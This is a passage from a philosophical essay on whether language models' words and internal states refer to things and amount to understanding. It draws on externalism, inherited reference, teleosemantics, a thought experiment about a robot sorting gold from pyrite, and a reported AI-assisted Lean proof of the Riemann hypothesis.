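Søgaard's main argument for reference is about translation. Researchers have matched the words of two languages by comparing the vectors that models learned for each, without any translated examples. Søgaard reasons that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. But the program by Goldstone and Rogosky, described earlier, matched the concepts of two simulated people using only the similarities among each person's own concepts. Two purely inferential networks can be matched if their structures are similar, so a successful match doesn't show that either network refers to anything.

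Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to another representation of the world, such as a vision model's vectors. He claims that the evidence supports weak reference, which seems right, but weak reference doesn't settle what in the world a representation refers to. Two robots that learned from the dealer who mistook pyrite for gold could refer perfectly to each other's states in this sense, whether those states represented gold or pyrite.

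He also thinks Newman's objection fails here, because the relation inside the model is fixed (the angle between vectors) and because a world model by definition has relations that people can interpret. Fixing the internal relation helps, but we also need to know which relation among things outside the model matters. If the answer is "the one that people recognise", an interpreter is choosing the content.

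Søgaard argues against position 5 by imagining a language model already so good at conversation that feedback training leaves every weight unchanged. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, yet position 5 seems to imply that the chatbot's words refer and the original's don't. If people then copied both files all over the internet, on this view half of the identical copies would understand language and the other half wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd.

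Many externalists wouldn't accept that two models that are alike inside must have the same content. A forged banknote can match a real one exactly, and making a million copies doesn't turn the forgeries into legal money. Putnam's duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth are also alike inside but refer to different liquids. A follower of Shea has an easier answer, that feedback which changed nothing may not have stabilised anything, so the two models could have the same content. Søgaard's argument works only against someone who thinks that a label such as "chatbot" makes the difference.

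He has a better argument against position 4. In it, two models train on the same text, which includes a sentence about Benny slamming a door. One model learns that people slam doors, while the other learns that "door" tends to follow "Benny". Both predict the sentence correctly, and both have the same causal connection to whatever the text is about. If that connection were enough for understanding, both models would understand the sentence equally well, and so would a model that had learned only that capital letters come after full stops.

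This shows that causal connections aren't enough for understanding, but they may still be enough for reference. A toddler who has learned the word "door" and nothing else might still be talking about doors. Søgaard also points out that outside causes don't fully determine what a model ends up like, because its random starting weights matter too. But this doesn't rule out causes being enough for reference either, since two children with very different brains can both learn to refer to gold.

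His own position combines internal structure with outside causes. He thinks structure is a natural way to fix the meaning of colour words, and chains of communication are a natural way to fix the reference of names. This is plausible and fits Block's view that a term's role determines what kind of relation to the world counts as its reference. But it is hard to say what a word means when structure and causes disagree. A model might read thousands of pages by people who call pyrite "gold" and give its density as 5 g/cm³. Its internal structure would then fit pyrite, but the word would have reached it through a chain of communication that began with gold.

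### Inheriting a reference

Position 4 has a long history in the philosophy of names. Kripke argued that a name passes from speaker to speaker, and that each new speaker can refer to its bearer without knowing who that is. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates this with Martha, who has been out of touch for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. Someone then tells her, falsely, that he wasn't born in the United States. Although this is all she has heard about him, when she repeats it she is saying something false about Obama.

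A language model gets its names from texts by people who belong to such chains, so Koch argues that its names refer too. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions at all, but he thinks the requirement is there to keep usage continuous. He thinks a model's design also does this, because engineers build it to use words as its training texts use them, and it can't decide to give a name to something else. Koch extends the argument from names to words like "gold", "water" and "money", which people can also introduce by pointing to examples.

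Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words the way people do. Some of the training texts record a person looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or apologising. A model can't see or feel regret, so it does neither. Koch's argument doesn't require this much similarity, since a blind person can use "red" to refer to the same colour as everyone else. Green still accepts Koch's conclusion, but has a simpler argument for it.

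Green borrows the idea of a phatic act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone performs a phatic act by producing words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. If Green said the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks"), knowing which word is the noun and which the verb but not what the sentence means, his words would still be about dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not form words. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one covers "every" and "not" as well as names.

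Defenders of inherited reference can also draw on Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers have dealt directly with the person or thing named and can add new information about it, while consumers only pass on what they have heard. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and a language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. On Millikan's theory of language, words survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers. A model repeats a word partly because of that history, unlike an ant that happens to trace the word in sand.

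These arguments make a good case that a chatbot's sentences are about things. But they also apply to the slips of paper that the man in the Chinese Room hands out. The slips contain real Chinese words, in grammatical order, with a history of use in China, and a sentence on one of them may well be true. Searle can accept all that, because the man still doesn't know what the sentence says.

### Meaning without intentions

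*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* rejects even the claim that a model's sentences have literal meaning. It argues that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't have those intentions.

The evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she believes it's the animal, but it's a baseball bat, and everyone else can see this. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention settled what "bat" meant. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. The paper argues that if a model writes this with no intention, nothing makes one reading correct. It adds that any string of marks could mean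 anything in some possible language, so the problem affects every word.

A speaker's intentions don't have to be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the sports equipment, and it's enough that the animal concept led her to speak. According to the paper, a model has nothing like this because it encodes "bat" as the same vector for both meanings.

That is true only before the first layer. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a language model starts with a fixed vector for each token and then updates it in every layer, using the words that came before. After a paragraph about caves, the vector for "bat" will differ from the vector for "bat" after a paragraph about cricket. So the model could have one internal state that leads it to write "bat" when the topic is animals and another when the topic is sport. The earlier sections discussed whether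 such states are about animals and sport or about two kinds of text. But the argument in question holds only if the model has no such states, and it could well have them.

The paper explains the appearance of meaning as a useful pretence. If an ant's trail happened to spell out the sentence about the bat, we would read it without thinking, and we could read a chatbot's output the same way. The paper calls this "ersatz" meaning. A photocopy of a book is different because it preserves what the author meant. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that a model's text could get its meaning from human text in a somewhat similar way, even when the sentences are new.

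The paper replies with another thought experiment. Suppose people spoke a language with English grammar but completely different meanings, and their texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts. A model trained on those texts would learn the same weights and write the same things as one trained on English, so its output doesn't depend on the meanings. An externalist can accept that the weights and output would be the same, since the two models would be like Putnam's duplicates, alike inside but connected to different things. It would also be very hard to keep the patterns the same. If "gold" meant bananas, people would write that gold goes brown within a week.

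Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out that new names are harder to explain by inheritance. Suppose someone describes an unfamiliar mineral to a chatbot, and the chatbot calls it "brellite" and discusses how brellite might have formed. The name seems to refer to the mineral, but no earlier text used it. They suggest that this would make sense if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own, at least on the view that a system has them whenever they explain its behaviour well. Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, and a follower of Koch might add that the words in the description inherit their reference in the usual way. That seems enough to explain how "brellite" refers. We also can't rule out that the user named the mineral by going along with the chatbot's word.

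### What the word means and what the state means

To test how much we can learn about a machine's internal states from inherited reference, we can give our robot a small screen that shows "This is gold" whenever K comes on. The engineers took the sentence from English, where "gold" refers to the metal, so the sentence is false when the screen shows it for the 15 pyrite stones.

K could mean "yellow reflection" and still have been correct all 110 times. The mistake would then be the engineers' decision to connect K to the sentence on the screen. They could reprogram the screen to display "This is yellow" or "This is heavy" without changing anything else in the robot. If K's meaning came from the sentence on the screen, it would change each time, even though the robot would sort the stones exactly as before.

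The same goes for Williams's example of the language model that still gives Warsaw as Poland's capital after the capital has moved. The model's answer is wrong about Poland, even if the internal state that produced it accurately represents what people write.

The word could affect the state if readers' reactions fed back into training. Suppose people test the stones with acid and complain whenever the screen wrongly displays "gold", and the engineers retrain the robot until the complaints stop. The public meaning of "gold" has then helped to determine which states survived, and on a teleosemantic theory K may come to mean gold. Without such feedback, the same screen would not affect what K means. So when a chatbot writes a true sentence about uranium, we can't infer that it has an internal state about uranium until we know more about how it learned to write such sentences.

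### Whether content is enough for understanding, or necessary

Even if K means gold, it doesn't follow that the robot understands gold. The robot can pick gold out, but it doesn't know that gold is a metal, that people value it, or that it comes from the ground. Similarly, a frog's state may mean "food" even though the frog doesn't understand nutrition. Coelho Mollo and Millière think content may be an important step towards understanding but is unlikely to be sufficient. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* draws a related distinction for beliefs and desires, which require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. It finds strong evidence that language models have the representations, but inconclusive evidence about the dispositions.

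It is less clear whether understanding requires content. It may, because understanding gold seems to include being able to get things wrong about it. If none of the robot's states are about gold, it can't have false beliefs about gold or misunderstand it. But the ICML paper discussed earlier argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world. People also seem to understand words such as "phlogiston" that turned out to refer to nothing. A sceptic about content could say that the robot understands gold if it can do enough of what people who understand gold can do.

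Sloman would have thought both sides were asking for too sharp an answer. In his view, understanding is a cluster of capacities, and a machine can have some without the others. Even a simple computer has a few of them, since it can follow instructions that refer to its own memory. Beyond a certain point, arguing about whether a machine *really* understands is arguing about a definition. He thought the ethical question of how we ought to treat such machines would remain.

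It seems most useful to ask separately whether the robot can sort gold from pyrite, draw conclusions from a stone's being gold, notice when two tests disagree, and work out which test to trust. The answers may differ, and from each we learn what we can rely on the robot to do. But we still need to know what its representations mean. Sorting gold from pyrite is a success only if the robot was supposed to find gold, and if K means "yellow reflection", the robot makes no mistake by applying K to pyrite, so there is none for it to notice.

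### Competence as evidence

An exam that asks people to explain a concept is a fair test of understanding, because people who can explain a concept can usually apply it too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that language models, by contrast, often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. In one example, a model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then failed to fill in a line of a poem so that it rhymed. When asked whether its line fit, it correctly answered that it didn't.

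A robot could fail in a similar way by reciting the density of gold and then grabbing pyrite. On a conceptual-role theory, "gold" has only part of the role in such a system that it has for us. The poem is more puzzling because the model could apply the rhyme scheme when judging a line but not when writing one. That looks more like failing to use the concept than lacking it. People do this too, and a football fan who can explain the offside rule may still miss an obvious offside. The study tested models that are old by current standards, so it is better evidence that a model can define a concept and still fail to apply it than of how often today's models do so.

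Mathematics provides a very different example. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed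 it.

A correct proof doesn't by itself show understanding. Lean checked every line, and hardly anyone would say that Lean understands prime numbers. Its task is much like that of the man with the rulebook. Finding a proof is different, because the rules permit an enormous number of next steps at every point and don't determine which ones lead to a proof. The achievement isn't Claude's alone, since Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). But whatever Claude contributed to such a difficult proof required an extraordinary command of how the concepts bear on one another.

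The zeros of a function are a problem for anyone who thinks that a concept must get its meaning from what triggers it, because they don't reflect light or set off sensors. Mathematicians understand zeros well without ever having had causal contact with them. For a mathematician, the meaning of "zero of this function" probably comes from definitions and inferences, which Claude also has.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that following the rules for "and" isn't enough to mean "and", because an electrical circuit can follow the same rules without expressing anything. On its view, the rules have that meaning only when they connect sentences that already mean something. This is a fair point about a circuit with two inputs, but it is less convincing for a body of mathematics in which thousands of terms constrain one another, since far fewer reinterpretations fit all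 of it.

Some rival interpretations do still fit, and they don't seem to matter. Mathematicians use the letter i for a square root of −1. But −i is also a square root of −1, and if we swapped the two everywhere, every fact about adding and multiplying complex numbers would stay true. The Riemann zeta function has zeros at about 1/2 + 14.13i and 1/2 − 14.13i. The swap exchanges them but doesn't affect the Riemann hypothesis, that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians' use of i doesn't determine which of the two roots it refers to, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand it. So we can understand a term even if its reference isn't fully determined, at least when the candidates play exactly the same role.

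Gold and pyrite don't have the same role, which limits what we can learn from the proof about other concepts. Even if a model deduced everything that follows from gold having 79 protons, we wouldn't know which stones in a box its internal state for "gold" applied to. To find out, we'd have to connect the model to the stones, see which ones it picked, and decide which of its choices were mistakes.
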